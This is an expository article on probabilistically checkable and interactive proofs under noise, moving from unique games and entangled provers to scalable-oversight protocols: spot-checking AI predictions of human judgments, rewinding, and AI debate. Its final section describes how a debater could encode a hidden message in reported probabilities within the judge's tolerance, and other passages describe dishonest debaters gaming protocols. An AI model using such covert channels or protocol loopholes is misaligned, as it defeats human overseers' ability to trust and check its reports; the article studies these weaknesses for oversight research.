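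Neither number leaves much room for improvement. A string of random bits satisfies half of the equations on average, so the soundness error can't be below 1/2. With perfect completeness, a true claim would give a system of equations with an exact solution. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, quickly determines whether one exists, so the verifier could check the claim without the prover. Such a PCP can exist for all of NP only if P = NP.

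An honest proof sometimes fails because the verifier deliberately adds noise. Each table in the proof should encode one of m options. The table for option i lists the i-th bit of every m-bit string. In a simplified version of the test, the verifier draws two random strings x and y and adds them bit by bit modulo 2. It then flips each bit of the result with probability ε to get a third string, z. Finally, it checks that the entries for x and y add up to the entry for z modulo 2. An honest table fails only if the noise flips bit i, which happens with probability ε.

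Without noise, a cheating prover could use a table that gives the sum of 101 different bits of each string, and it would pass every time even though it doesn't encode a single option. With noise, a sum of k bits passes with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)^k)/2. For ε = 1%, this is 99% for the honest table but only 56.5% for the sum of 101 bits. A sum of three bits still passes 97% of the time, but it points to only three options, and picking one at random is right often enough for the rest of the soundness proof.

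A proof that the verifier sometimes rejects even when intact can be easier to check when damaged, because the verifier reads less of it. If ε = 1% and each bit the verifier reads has a 1% chance of being wrong, completeness is at least 96% and the soundness error is 51%. By the same formula as before, 69 runs are enough, reading 207 bits in total, compared with 1,920 bits for the 16-bit verifier.

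### Unique games

A verifier needs only two queries if it reads symbols from a larger alphabet. Such a proof is equivalent to a game with two provers who can't communicate. The verifier sends each prover a question and decides from their two answers whether to accept. Fei and colleagues explain that, for general games of this kind, the PCP theorem and parallel repetition together give perfect completeness and any soundness error above zero.

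In a unique game, each answer from one prover leaves exactly one acceptable answer for the other. For example, if the answers are numbers from 0 to 9, a check might require the answer to question 7 to be 3 more than the answer to question 2, modulo 10.

If some set of answers passes every check, an algorithm can find it easily. It guesses the answer to one question, uses the checks to work out the answers to connected questions, and continues until no questions are left or two answers conflict. One of the ten possible guesses must work. If the questions form several unconnected groups, the algorithm treats each group separately. A PCP with unique checks and perfect completeness would therefore let anyone settle claims in NP quickly without a prover.

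This method does not work if even the best answers fail 1% of the checks. A chain of 100 randomly chosen checks avoids all the bad ones only about 37% of the time, and nobody knows which ones are bad. Eldan and Moshkovitz conclude that to find hard unique games, one has to look at games whose best possible score is just below 1.

Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that such games are as hard as possible. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-written proof of this Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states that, for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, a polynomial-time procedure turns each instance of 3SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, into a unique game with a fixed alphabet. If the 3SAT formula has a solution, some set of answers passes at least a fraction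 1 − ε of the checks. If not, no set of answers passes more than a fraction δ. Earlier work had reached an arbitrarily small δ, but only guaranteed answers that pass about half the checks when the formula has a solution (*UG-Hardness to NP-Hardness by Losing Half*, 2022).

The new proof also relies on noise. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes its main new component as an encoding combined with a kind of noise that rarely changes the honest answer but exposes cheating tables. The drawback is an alphabet whose size grows like a tower of exponentials as the honest failure rate shrinks. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as calling the encoding "completely new" and "bizarre".

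The theorem shows that every claim in NP has a two-query proof with unique checks, in which the honest failure rate and the soundness error can both be made as low as one likes. The honest failure rate can't be zero unless P = NP. General two-query proofs already have perfect completeness, so the theorem doesn't help someone who only wants to check a claim. Its main consequences are for optimization problems, where it implies that slightly beating certain standard approximations is NP-hard.

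The unavoidable failures come from the uniqueness of the checks, and allowing a few more acceptable answers removes them. Fei and colleagues proved in October 2026 that perfect completeness is possible when each answer from one prover leaves four acceptable answers for the other, even if each answer from the second prover still leaves only one for the first. *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists a result on perfect completeness for games that leave two acceptable answers.

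### Certifying that a quantity is nearly right

One problem the new results settle is Max-Cut, which asks for a division of a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. The best known algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and OpenAI's release includes a proof that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. But a prover that has found a good division can still convince a verifier that it is good without the verifier reading the whole network.

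Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld, in *Fast approximate PCPs*, developed proofs for data sets of this size. An ordinary PCP verifier reads the entire claim to decide where to look in the proof, but theirs reads only a small part of the data and checks only that an answer is nearly right. If the claimed output is correct, such as a lower bound that holds, some proof must make the verifier accept with probability at least 3/4. If the output is too far off, the verifier must reject with probability at least 3/4, whatever the proof. The verifier may accept or reject an output that is only slightly off.

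In the simplest case, where all links count equally, the proof is a table that gives the group of each node. Suppose the prover claims that 70% of links run between the groups, and the verifier should reject if no division achieves more than 65%. The verifier draws links at random and looks up the groups of the two nodes each link connects. About 1,100 links are enough for a network of any size. If each entry it reads has a 1% chance of being wrong, the share of links that appear to run between the groups can fall by two percentage points. The verifier then has to distinguish 68% from 65%, which takes about 3,100 links. Damage doesn't help a cheating prover, because a damaged table still describes some division of the network. The honest prover doesn't need the best division, since it can certify whichever one it has.

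Another protocol checks that the entries in a list are distinct. Ergün and colleagues give the example of a company that shows advertisers a list of the machines that visited its website and might pad it with duplicates. The verifier picks a random position in the list, sends the prover the entry, and asks which position it came from. An honest prover can always answer if the entry appears only once, but if it appears more than once, the prover is right at most half the time, for the same reason as in the graph protocol.

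If fewer than 90% of the entries are distinct, each question exposes the prover with probability at least 5%, so 28 questions are enough to expose it with the required probability of 3/4. Without a prover, if a million entries include 100,000 pairs of duplicates, the verifier would have to read about 3,000 entries to expect to see one repeat.

The approximate guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes by the prover. An honest prover that gives the wrong position 2% of the time answers all 28 questions correctly only 57% of the time. The verifier can allow for this by asking 80 questions and accepting up to two wrong answers. It then accepts the honest prover about 78% of the time and a padded list at most 23% of the time.

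These guarantees require the prover's answers to be fixed in advance. Ergün and colleagues suggest giving the proof to a trusted third party or using cryptography to make the prover commit to it.

### When noise takes away the provers' power

In all these cases, honest errors make a proof take more work to check, but the same claims remain provable. Noise can also make claims unprovable, as it does when two provers share quantum entanglement.

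Without entanglement, two provers who can't communicate can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any claim in NEXP, the class of claims that have conventional proofs of exponential length. Entanglement gives the provers correlated measurement results without letting them send messages. It makes some games, including unique games, easier to analyse. But in 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that provers with unlimited perfect entanglement can prove every claim in RE, which contains every true claim that a program could eventually confirm, such as the claim that a given program will halt.

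Their protocols need perfect EPR pairs, the standard unit of entanglement. If each prover holds half of a pair and both make the same measurement, they get the same random bit. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the pairs are imperfect in *The Computational Advantage of MIP* Vanishes in the Presence of Noise*. In their basic model, the provers share as many pairs as they like, but each pair is independently subject to a small constant amount of noise. With 1% noise, for example, a pair behaves like two unrelated random bits 1% of the time and like a perfect pair otherwise. The provers have unlimited computing power and make no errors in their own operations.

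Dong and colleagues proved that provers who share noisy entangled pairs and give answers of constant length can prove exactly the claims in NEXP, so entanglement doesn't let them prove anything more. This holds for any constant amount of noise, however small. The limit comes from the noise rather than the short answers, because the same paper proves that provers with perfect pairs can prove every claim in RE with answers of constant length.

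Unlimited noisy pairs can't replace a few perfect ones, even though the total amount of entanglement grows without bound. Provers who could talk to each other would be able to distil good pairs from many noisy ones, but the protocol forbids communication, so noise weakens any strategy that combines many pairs. At 1% noise, a joint measurement on k pairs keeps only a fraction 0.99^k of its correlation, which is less than 1% for 500 pairs. The remaining correlation depends mainly on small groups of pairs, and Dong and colleagues show that such a strategy has a short classical description that is easy to check. In Håstad's test, the same kind of decay exposes tables that add up too many bits, but here it destroys the correlations that honest provers need.

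The noise in this model affects cheating provers as well as honest ones. Giving perfect pairs to the cheating provers alone would not help the verifier, because any protocol that is sound against provers with perfect pairs is also sound against provers with noisy ones. The NEXP limit therefore still applies. For answers of polynomial length, Minglong Qin and Penghui Yao proved earlier that an ordinary computer could settle every claim that provers with noisy pairs can prove, which rules out RE. Their time bound is much larger than for NEXP, so it leaves open whether noisy entanglement gives some advantage with these longer answers.

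## Spot-checking computations that depend on fallible judgments

A lawyer can serve as the oracle and an AI model as the prover. The model predicts what the lawyer would say about each clause of a contract and combines the predictions into a verdict on the whole contract. The verifier can then check a few predictions by asking the lawyer. An honest error here is a prediction that the lawyer would not confirm.

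### Why classical proofs cannot handle an oracle

A proof system relativises if its guarantees hold for every oracle that the prover and the verifier can both consult. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. A proof that depends on the oracle's inner workings would not apply to human judgment.

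Sum-check does not relativise, meaning that it does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle, which here is the lawyer. It turns the computation into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x. The verifier then evaluates the polynomial at random points, where the variables are usually neither 0 nor 1. Suppose one step asks the lawyer about clause 6, which is 110 in binary. At a random point, the verifier might need the lawyer's opinion of clause (3, 5, 2). No such clause exists, and invented answers would almost never fit a polynomial of low degree. No other protocol can solve the problem in general, because Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that Shamir's theorem almost surely fails when the parties have access to a random oracle.

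### When every answer matters

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved a stronger limit. For any time bound t, some t-step computation with a random oracle has no interactive proof in which the verifier queries the oracle only o(t) times. This remains true even if the messages are as long as the computation, the proof only has to stop cheating provers with limited computing power, and the honest prover may fail a third of the time, so relaxing completeness doesn't help.

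To illustrate the argument, suppose the claim is that an odd number of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have the answer yes. The claim is true, and an honest prover convinces the verifier of it with probability 2/3. The verifier asks the oracle 100 of the questions. Flipping the oracle's answer to one question, chosen at random, makes the claim false. A cheating prover can then run the honest prover's program with the old answer. The verifier sees a difference only if it asks that question, which has a 10% chance of happening, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − 1/10, or about 57%. Limiting the cheating prover's computing power doesn't help, because it does no more work than the honest prover.

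The argument fails if no single answer can change the output. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when a fraction ε of the answers change. If 700 of 1,000 answers are yes, for example, changing 199 of them can't overturn the majority, so the computation is robust at 19.9%. A vote of 501 to 499 is not robust. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, which rules out a plain majority vote. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires it only on the input in question. Robustness is a special case of fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily errors in subclaims overturn a main claim.

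Robustness is a demanding assumption. If all 1,000 passages of a contract must be correct and one reviewer judges each, a single changed answer can overturn the verdict. A majority vote on each passage helps little. With 11 reviewers per passage, six changed answers out of 11,000 can still overturn the verdict, so the computation is robust to only five changes, or about 0.045% of the answers. A verifier that samples 1/ε answers, where ε is this fraction, would need about 2,200 judgments, more than the 1,000 needed for one person to check every passage. Redundancy protects the verdict against scattered mistakes, but verifying this kind of computation still takes many judgments. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

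### Checking a list without reading it

Chen and colleagues begin with nonadaptive computations, whose questions are all fixed before any are answered. The prover runs the computation and obtains a list of ℓ questions and answers. The prover now claims that this list leads to the stated output, and the verifier wants to check that claim while reading only a few entries.

It does this with an interactive proof of proximity, which Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson introduced in 2013. This works like a PCP of proximity, except that the verifier exchanges messages with a prover instead of reading a written proof. The verifier rejects with high probability if at least a fraction ε of the input would have to change to meet the required condition. If the computation is ε-robust and the claimed output is false, no list that differs from the true one in less than a fraction ε of its entries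 leads to the claimed output. The verifier would therefore reject if it could look up entries in the true list.

Only the prover has the list of oracle queries and answers, so the verifier asks the prover for the entries it needs and checks each answer by sending the query to the oracle. It also uses GKR, the protocol for delegating circuit evaluation, to check that the computation really makes those queries. Entries that pass both checks must match the true list.

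The proof of proximity takes more work as ε grows. Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025) explain why, for a closely related protocol, in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*. The parties repeat GKR until its soundness error is so small that, with high probability, none of the lists near the true one can pass. With 1,000 yes-or-no answers and ε = 4%, there are about 10^72 such lists, so the parties need hundreds of repetitions.

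The verifier's running time therefore contains one term proportional to εℓ, which grows with ε, and one proportional to 1/ε, which shrinks. With a million answers, these terms are 40,000 and 25 at ε = 4%, and both are 1,000 at ε = 0.1%. A computation that is robust at 4% is also robust at 0.1%, so the verifier can choose the smaller value to save computing time. But it then asks the oracle 40 times as many questions, and if the oracle is a lawyer, the extra questions cost more than the computing time saved.

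### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Many computations are adaptive, meaning that some answers determine later questions. For example, a lawyer may have to decide whether a clause makes the seller liable before deciding whether a cap on that liability is valid. Chen and colleagues arrange such questions in d levels, where each question depends only on answers from lower levels.

With two levels, the verifier runs the proof of proximity as before and receives some entries from level 2. It must then check that the questions in these entries follow from the level-1 answers. A second proof of proximity shows only that they follow from some list close to the true level-1 list. There may be many such lists, and the prover could pick one after seeing which entries the verifier requested.

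To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of each level at the start. If a list of numbers differs from a known list in at most one place, two sums are enough to identify it. For the list 4, 7, 2, the ordinary sum is 13, and the sum weighted by position is 4 + 2·7 + 3·2 = 24. Adding 5 to the second number raises the ordinary sum by 5 and the weighted sum by 10, which reveals the size and place of the change. In general, 2k sums of this kind identify a list with up to k changes. Each proof of proximity must also show that the lists match their checksums. At each level, at most one nearby list matches the checksum, so the prover has to stick to that list. The verifier works down from the top level and uses GKR to check the questions in level 1.

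### A commitment instead of many proofs

The third protocol is simpler, but it is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. The prover writes down the whole list and sends the root of a hash tree, a short fingerprint that commits it to every entry. It then uses a protocol by Joe Kilian to prove that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, with short proofs that they match the fingerprint, and the verifier asks the oracle each question.

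If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers in the list must be wrong. If ε = 4% and the verifier samples 50 entries, it misses all the wrong ones with probability at most 0.96^50, or about 13%. A larger sample lowers this probability. The prover can't tailor its answers to the sample because it commits to the list before the verifier chooses which entries to check.

### A polynomial oracle needs one question

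Chen and colleagues also consider an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial. The computation then doesn't have to be robust, because two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because it changes the oracle at a single point.

Suppose the oracle squares its input and the computation asks for the squares of 3 and 5. The prover commits to a polynomial for the questions, G(i) = 1 + 2i, and one for the answers, F(i) = (1 + 2i)². It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then draws a random number, say 10, and the prover reveals that G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 441. The verifier asks the oracle for the value at 21 and compares. A prover that falsified even one answer would need a different polynomial F, which would almost surely give the wrong value at the random point.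 (The real protocol uses arithmetic in a very large finite field.)

Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but then something must answer questions about points that correspond to no entry. A computer that holds the whole database could answer them, but a human judge could not.

The table compares the four protocols. D is the computation's depth, the length of its longest chain of steps, and n is the length of its input. The table leaves out logarithmic factors, the length of the questions, and factors that depend on the required level of security.

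| Protocol | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, nonadaptive | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D | any prover |
| Robust, d levels | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD | any prover |
| Robust, hash commitment | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant | polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle | n | 1 | constant | polynomial-time provers |

In all four protocols, the verifier needs a description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. The protocols don't cover tasks that nobody knows how to break down this way.

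### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues replace the hash commitment with the verifier's ability to rewind an AI model. After the model has worked out its list, the verifier saves a snapshot of it, asks for one entry, and restores the snapshot before asking for the next. The restored model has no record of earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them and behaves as if it had fixed its list in advance. This requires no cryptography and works against provers with unlimited computing power, unless they can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because AI is testing assumptions about which problems are hard. They cite AI-discovered results directed against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3SAT takes exponential time.

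For a soundness error of 1/3, the verifier asks the oracle approximately 1.8/ε questions, or 45 at ε = 4%. After studying the circuit once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to n + 1/ε plus the length of the output.

An experiment tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that uses six pixels of an image and correctly identifies the digit 59.4% of the time. The computation queried it on up to 67 million random six-pixel sets and took a majority vote on a proposed digit. Typically, about 30% of the answers could change without affecting the result. The verifier needed only 74 to 80 oracle queries for a soundness error of 2^−40. At the largest size, the verifier took 12% of the time of a direct run of the computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

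Guan and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They selected images on which the vote was robust, and point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many answers itself. The protocol is useful for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions.

### Counting mismatches instead of forbidding them

The prover in the MNIST experiment looked up the oracle's answers in a table, so it never got one wrong. The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, so a prover that mispredicted 1% of the answers would have passed 76 checks only 47% of the time, although the computation could tolerate 30 times as many errors.

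The protocols assume that the oracle always answers the same question the same way. In practice, some mismatches would come from the judge, because a lawyer who changes their mind between two readings can make a correct prediction look wrong. The relevant rate η is therefore how often the prover's recorded answer differs from the one the verifier gets.

If the verifier samples 50 answers and rejects on any mismatch, a cheating prover at ε = 4% has at most a 13% chance of passing. An honest prover with an error rate of η = 4% also has only a 13% chance, while one with η = 1% has a 61% chance. With a larger sample, the verifier is harder to fool but also rejects honest provers more often.

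A verifier can avoid this by counting mismatches. For a nonadaptive, ε-robust computation and the protocol with the hash commitment, the verifier samples n entries at random and accepts if at most 0.54εn of them are wrong. This rule is derived here from the definitions of Chen and colleagues, who do not state such a theorem.

Consider an honest prover whose list contains at most a fraction ε/4 of wrong answers. Because the computation is robust, these errors don't change the output, so the prover's claim is true and it can prove that its own list leads to that output. The verifier expects at most εn/4 mismatches. If the claim is false, by contrast, any list that leads to it has more than a fraction ε of wrong answers, and the verifier expects more than εn mismatches. Chernoff's inequality, which bounds how far such counts stray from their averages, limits the probability of a wrong verdict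 to e^(−εn/8) in both cases. To push it down to β, the verifier therefore needs at most

n = 8 ln(1/β)/ε

samples. For ε = 4% and β = 0.1%, that is 1,382. Exact binomial probabilities give smaller numbers. The table compares the two rules at ε = 4%, where the counting rule is designed to accept a prover with 1% errors.

| Allowed failure probability | Samples if any mismatch means rejection | Chance that a prover with 1% errors passes | Samples with counting | Mismatches allowed |
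|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 48% | 261 | 5 |
| 1% | 113 | 32% | 532 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 170 | 18% | 942 | 20 |

At the strictest level, tolerating errors means the verifier must ask the oracle 5.5 times as many questions. Accepting error rates up to ε/2 instead of ε/4 would roughly triple the sample again. The errors don't have to be independent, because the verifier picks entries at random and so only the fraction of wrong answers in the list matters. A model that is right 99% of the time on average may still exceed the tolerated error rate on an unusually difficult contract.

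The rule also works with rewinding, where the prover's list is likewise fixed before the sampling. But it can't simply replace the strict check in the protocols that use proofs of proximity, because their soundness depends on every entry the verifier reads being true. The prover supplies these entries after learning which ones the verifier wants, so if the verifier allowed a few mismatches, a cheating prover could put false answers where they would help it most. The protocol for low-degree oracles doesn't tolerate errors either. If the prover gets a single value of F wrong, it commits to the wrong polynomial and almost surely fails. It can protect itself by computing more values than it needs and correcting the errors before it commits, as in self-correction.

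Adaptive questions make it harder to define an error. One early mistake can change all the later questions, so an honest prover's list may differ from the true one almost everywhere, and comparing the two entry by entry would count a single mistake as hundreds. Chen and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the later questions after each change. Guan and colleagues count only the answers that are wrong for the questions the prover reached, which leaves the sample sizes above unchanged.

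But the robustness assumption is then much harder to satisfy. Suppose the first of 1,000 questions is which country's law governs the contract. If the prover gets this wrong and answers the other 999 questions correctly under the wrong law, only 0.1% of its answers are errors, so it easily passes the counting rule even if its verdict on the contract is wrong. Such a computation is not robust at 4%, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The verifier could put the first question to the oracle itself, but it would need a way to identify such influential questions in advance.

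## Debate with a noisy judge and estimated probabilities

A few spot checks will usually miss a single wrong answer. In a debate, a second prover looks for it, because that prover wins if the first one's claim fails.

### Debate between perfect players

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game between two AI models, Alice and Bob. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

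They support it with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer with polynomial memory can solve. Every such problem has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right verdict. A single prover can achieve the same through the sum-check protocol, but debate doesn't need to turn the computation into a polynomial.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range. The true counts are four below 8 and two from 8 to 15, so at least one of her counts is wrong. If she says four and three, Bob picks the upper half and she has to split that. After four splits she is defending a claim about a single number, such as "15 is prime", which the judge can check. For numbers of up to 200 bits, 200 splits are enough.

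The judge has little to do, but the honest debater has to know every count. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or 2^100 for n = 200. A single mistake can also lose an honest Bob the debate, because if he points to a half that Alice counted correctly, she no longer has a lie to defend. Suppose Alice always puts her whole error into one half, and Bob picks the wrong half 1% of the time. He gets through 200 splits without a mistake only 13% of the time.

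Irving and colleagues also tried the game with a fallible judge, a six-pixel digit classifier like the one in the MNIST experiment. It is right 59.4% of the time when the pixels are chosen at random. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images. When any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, that fell to 74.4%. Both debaters searched through thousands of continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so the result is better evidence about near-optimal play than about trained models. When the liar still won, it had mostly passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9.

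### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that if a circuit with s gates computes the answer, the judge has to read at most log2 s + 3 bits of the debate, however long the debate is.

Suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0. She writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate to challenge. For a circuit with 2^20 gates (about a million), the judge reads 20 bits to see which gate Bob named, and then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice gave it the value 1; otherwise Alice wins.

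The same method shortens other debates. Alice writes out the computation that the judge would have carried out, and Bob looks for a mistake in it, so for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This leaves little room for improvement, because if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least 20 bits, or at least 17 if the judge may choose bits at random and be wrong a third of the time.

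Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the judge reads all 23 bits correctly, but misreading just one can reverse the verdict. Suppose Alice's claim is false, and she has given the right value for every gate except the last. That gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. They are, but she writes 0 for the output. If the judge misreads any bit of Bob's message, they check a gate that Alice got right and declare her the winner. If they misread either of the faulty gate's inputs, the gate looks correct and she wins again. Misreading the gate's output doesn't help her, because an output of 1 also means that Bob wins. An error in any one of the other 22 bits reverses the verdict.

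Misreadings are less likely to make an honest Alice lose, because a misread gate number only leads the judge to another correct gate. She can lose only if the judge misreads one of the three gate values. A judge who misreads each bit 1% of the time will accept the false claim about 20% of the time, but reject a true one only about 3% of the time. If the misreadings are independent, the judge can reduce the chance of accepting the false claim to below 1% by reading every bit three times and taking the majority.

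### Honest debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to run in polynomial time, while the dishonest one may have unlimited computing power. As in spot-checking, the provers predict the answers of an oracle that represents human judgment, and the judge can ask real people.

If the oracle always answers the same question the same way, the judge needs to ask it only once. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a contract with 1,000 passages, Alice predicts the lawyer's opinion of each, Bob picks one prediction to challenge, and the lawyer reads only that passage. The computation doesn't have to be robust. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more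 than the computation takes.

The protocol doesn't tolerate honest errors, though. If Alice mispredicts the lawyer's opinion of a single passage, Bob can point to it and win. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the protocol also covers fewer problems than the original model. The protocol needs a computation that a person could check step by step, given enough time. In longer arguments, a dishonest debater may be able to include a flaw that the honest one can't feasibly find.

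### Debating probabilities

People don't all give the same answer. If three-quarters of lawyers consider a clause fair, neither "fair" nor "unfair" is a wrong prediction. Irving and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could exploit this, but they left the problem open. Suppose a computation asks 100 questions on which opinion is evenly divided, and Alice reports "yes" for all of them. Each answer is plausible, so Bob can't point to any one of them as an error, but an honest run would give this combination only about once in 10^30 runs.

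In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for such an oracle, Alice begins each round by stating the probability that the next answer is yes, given the answers so far. Alice and Bob then each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The answer is yes if the fractional part of their sum is no greater than Alice's probability. For example, if that probability is 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and its fractional part is 0.43, so the answer is yes. If either debater picks a number uniformly at random, the fractional part is uniform too, whatever the other debater does. Alice can therefore influence the answers only by misstating a probability.

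After each round, Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's latest probability is wrong. The judge then asks the oracle that round's question many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability. If the difference reaches a fixed tolerance, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the computation's final output decides the winner. When Alice's probabilities are accurate, Bob can't escape a likely defeat by stopping the debate, because the judge's test will almost always confirm the probability he challenges.

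In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice reviews the studies and leaves one out because its methods are flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The theorem covers computations that output yes with probability above 2/3 when the claim is true and below 1/3 when it is false. If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time against any Bob. If it is false, any Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time against an honest Bob. By the formula for repeated runs, running 346 debates brings both error probabilities below 1 in 1,000.

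### Why small errors do not add up

Bob can win a dispute only if the error in Alice's probability is large enough for the test to detect, so a dishonest Alice can shift every probability slightly. Over thousands of rounds, these small shifts could change the verdict. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. This means that, for every input, if each of the oracle's answer probabilities changes by at most δ, the probability that the computation outputs yes changes by at most Kδ.

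A computation that picks one clause at random and returns a lawyer's opinion of it has K = 1. A majority vote of 1,001 people has a K of about 25 when opinion is almost evenly divided. A computation that requires all 1,000 passages of a contract to pass is far more sensitive. If each passage passes with probability 99.97%, the contract passes 74% of the time. If Alice lowers each probability by 0.1 percentage points, the contract passes 27% of the time, so K is at least 468.

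For any computation, K is at most proportional to the number of steps T. But the number of questions the judge asks grows like K², so the protocol saves the judge work only if K is well below the square root of T.

The proof treats Alice's probabilities as the answers of a slightly different oracle. Unless her errors are large enough for an honest Bob to stop the debate and win, all her probabilities are within 1/d of the true ones, where d is fixed in advance by the protocol. The debate then amounts to an ordinary run of the computation with the altered oracle, so the probability of a yes changes by at most K/d, regardless of the number of rounds. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, which keeps the change below 1/150. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked version of the proof, written in Lean.

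### The constants for K = 1

In a dispute, the judge draws 192d² ln 100 samples, and Alice loses if the result differs from her probability by at least 1/(4d). For K = 1, d is 150, so the tolerance is 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points) and the judge needs about 19.9 million samples. For K = 10, the tolerance is ten times smaller and the judge needs about two billion samples.

These constants come from the proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not tune them for practical use. The Lean version has different ones, which they advise readers to trust in case of doubt. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same confidence with a sixth of the samples. Setting d to 30K instead of 150K reduces the number of samples another 25-fold, and the same proof still gives a completeness of 60.8% and a soundness error of 42.7%. For K = 1, the judge then still needs about 133,000 people's answers on one clause,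 with a tolerance of 0.83 percentage points. Better bounds can't lower this number much further, because measuring a share of opinion this precisely takes tens of thousands of answers when opinion is divided.

The honest debater also has to be very accurate. The judge's estimate is usually within 1/(8d) of the true probability, so Alice almost always wins a dispute if her error is below 1/(8d), almost always loses if it is 3/(8d) or more, and may win or lose in between. With the original constants and K = 1, these thresholds are 0.083 and 0.25 percentage points. A language model that predicts 75% agreement when the true figure is 76% would be very accurate by ordinary standards, but Bob could stop the debate at that question and win.

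For a computation of 1,000 steps, honest debaters in the proof reach the required accuracy by sampling the oracle about 50 million times per step. A trained model would have to sample its own predictions instead, and more sampling would not correct a model that is slightly wrong about what people think. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the protocol can be adapted to debaters with only approximate knowledge of the oracle. They also leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions, since the judge's test only measures what people would say.

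### Information hidden within the tolerance

A debater can also use the tolerance to send a hidden message without changing the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) demonstrates this for the protocol with probabilities. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice wants to reveal whether neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody has asked her. She raises every probability by a small amount Δ if it did, and lowers every probability by Δ if it did not.

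If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob almost never stops the debate, and Alice's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes. Holland and colleagues prove that the answers still reveal information about her secret, and that over T rounds this information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a cap that depends on how uncertain the secret was initially. The proof assumes that every true probability is between 1% and 99%, because nearly certain answers can carry little signal.

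With K = 1 and the original constants, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so the message gets through very slowly. Suppose every true probability is one half and a reader counts the yes answers. After 1,000 rounds, the reader can guess the secret correctly only about 51% of the time. Reaching 98% takes about 5.8 million rounds. Loosening the tolerance to make disputes practical also lets the message through faster. With d = 30, the shift can be five times larger, and 230,000 rounds are enough to reach 98%.

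The exact probabilities Alice reports can reveal the secret much faster than the answers do. If she estimates each probability from 1,000 samples, an honest report has three decimal places. Shifting it up by 0.0004 makes the fourth decimal a 4, and shifting it down makes it a 6, so a single report reveals the secret. In the analysis of Holland and colleagues, the judge sees a report only if Bob stops the debate, but anyone who later reads a full record would see all of them. Rounding the reports would remove these digits, but the tolerance would then have to cover the rounding error.

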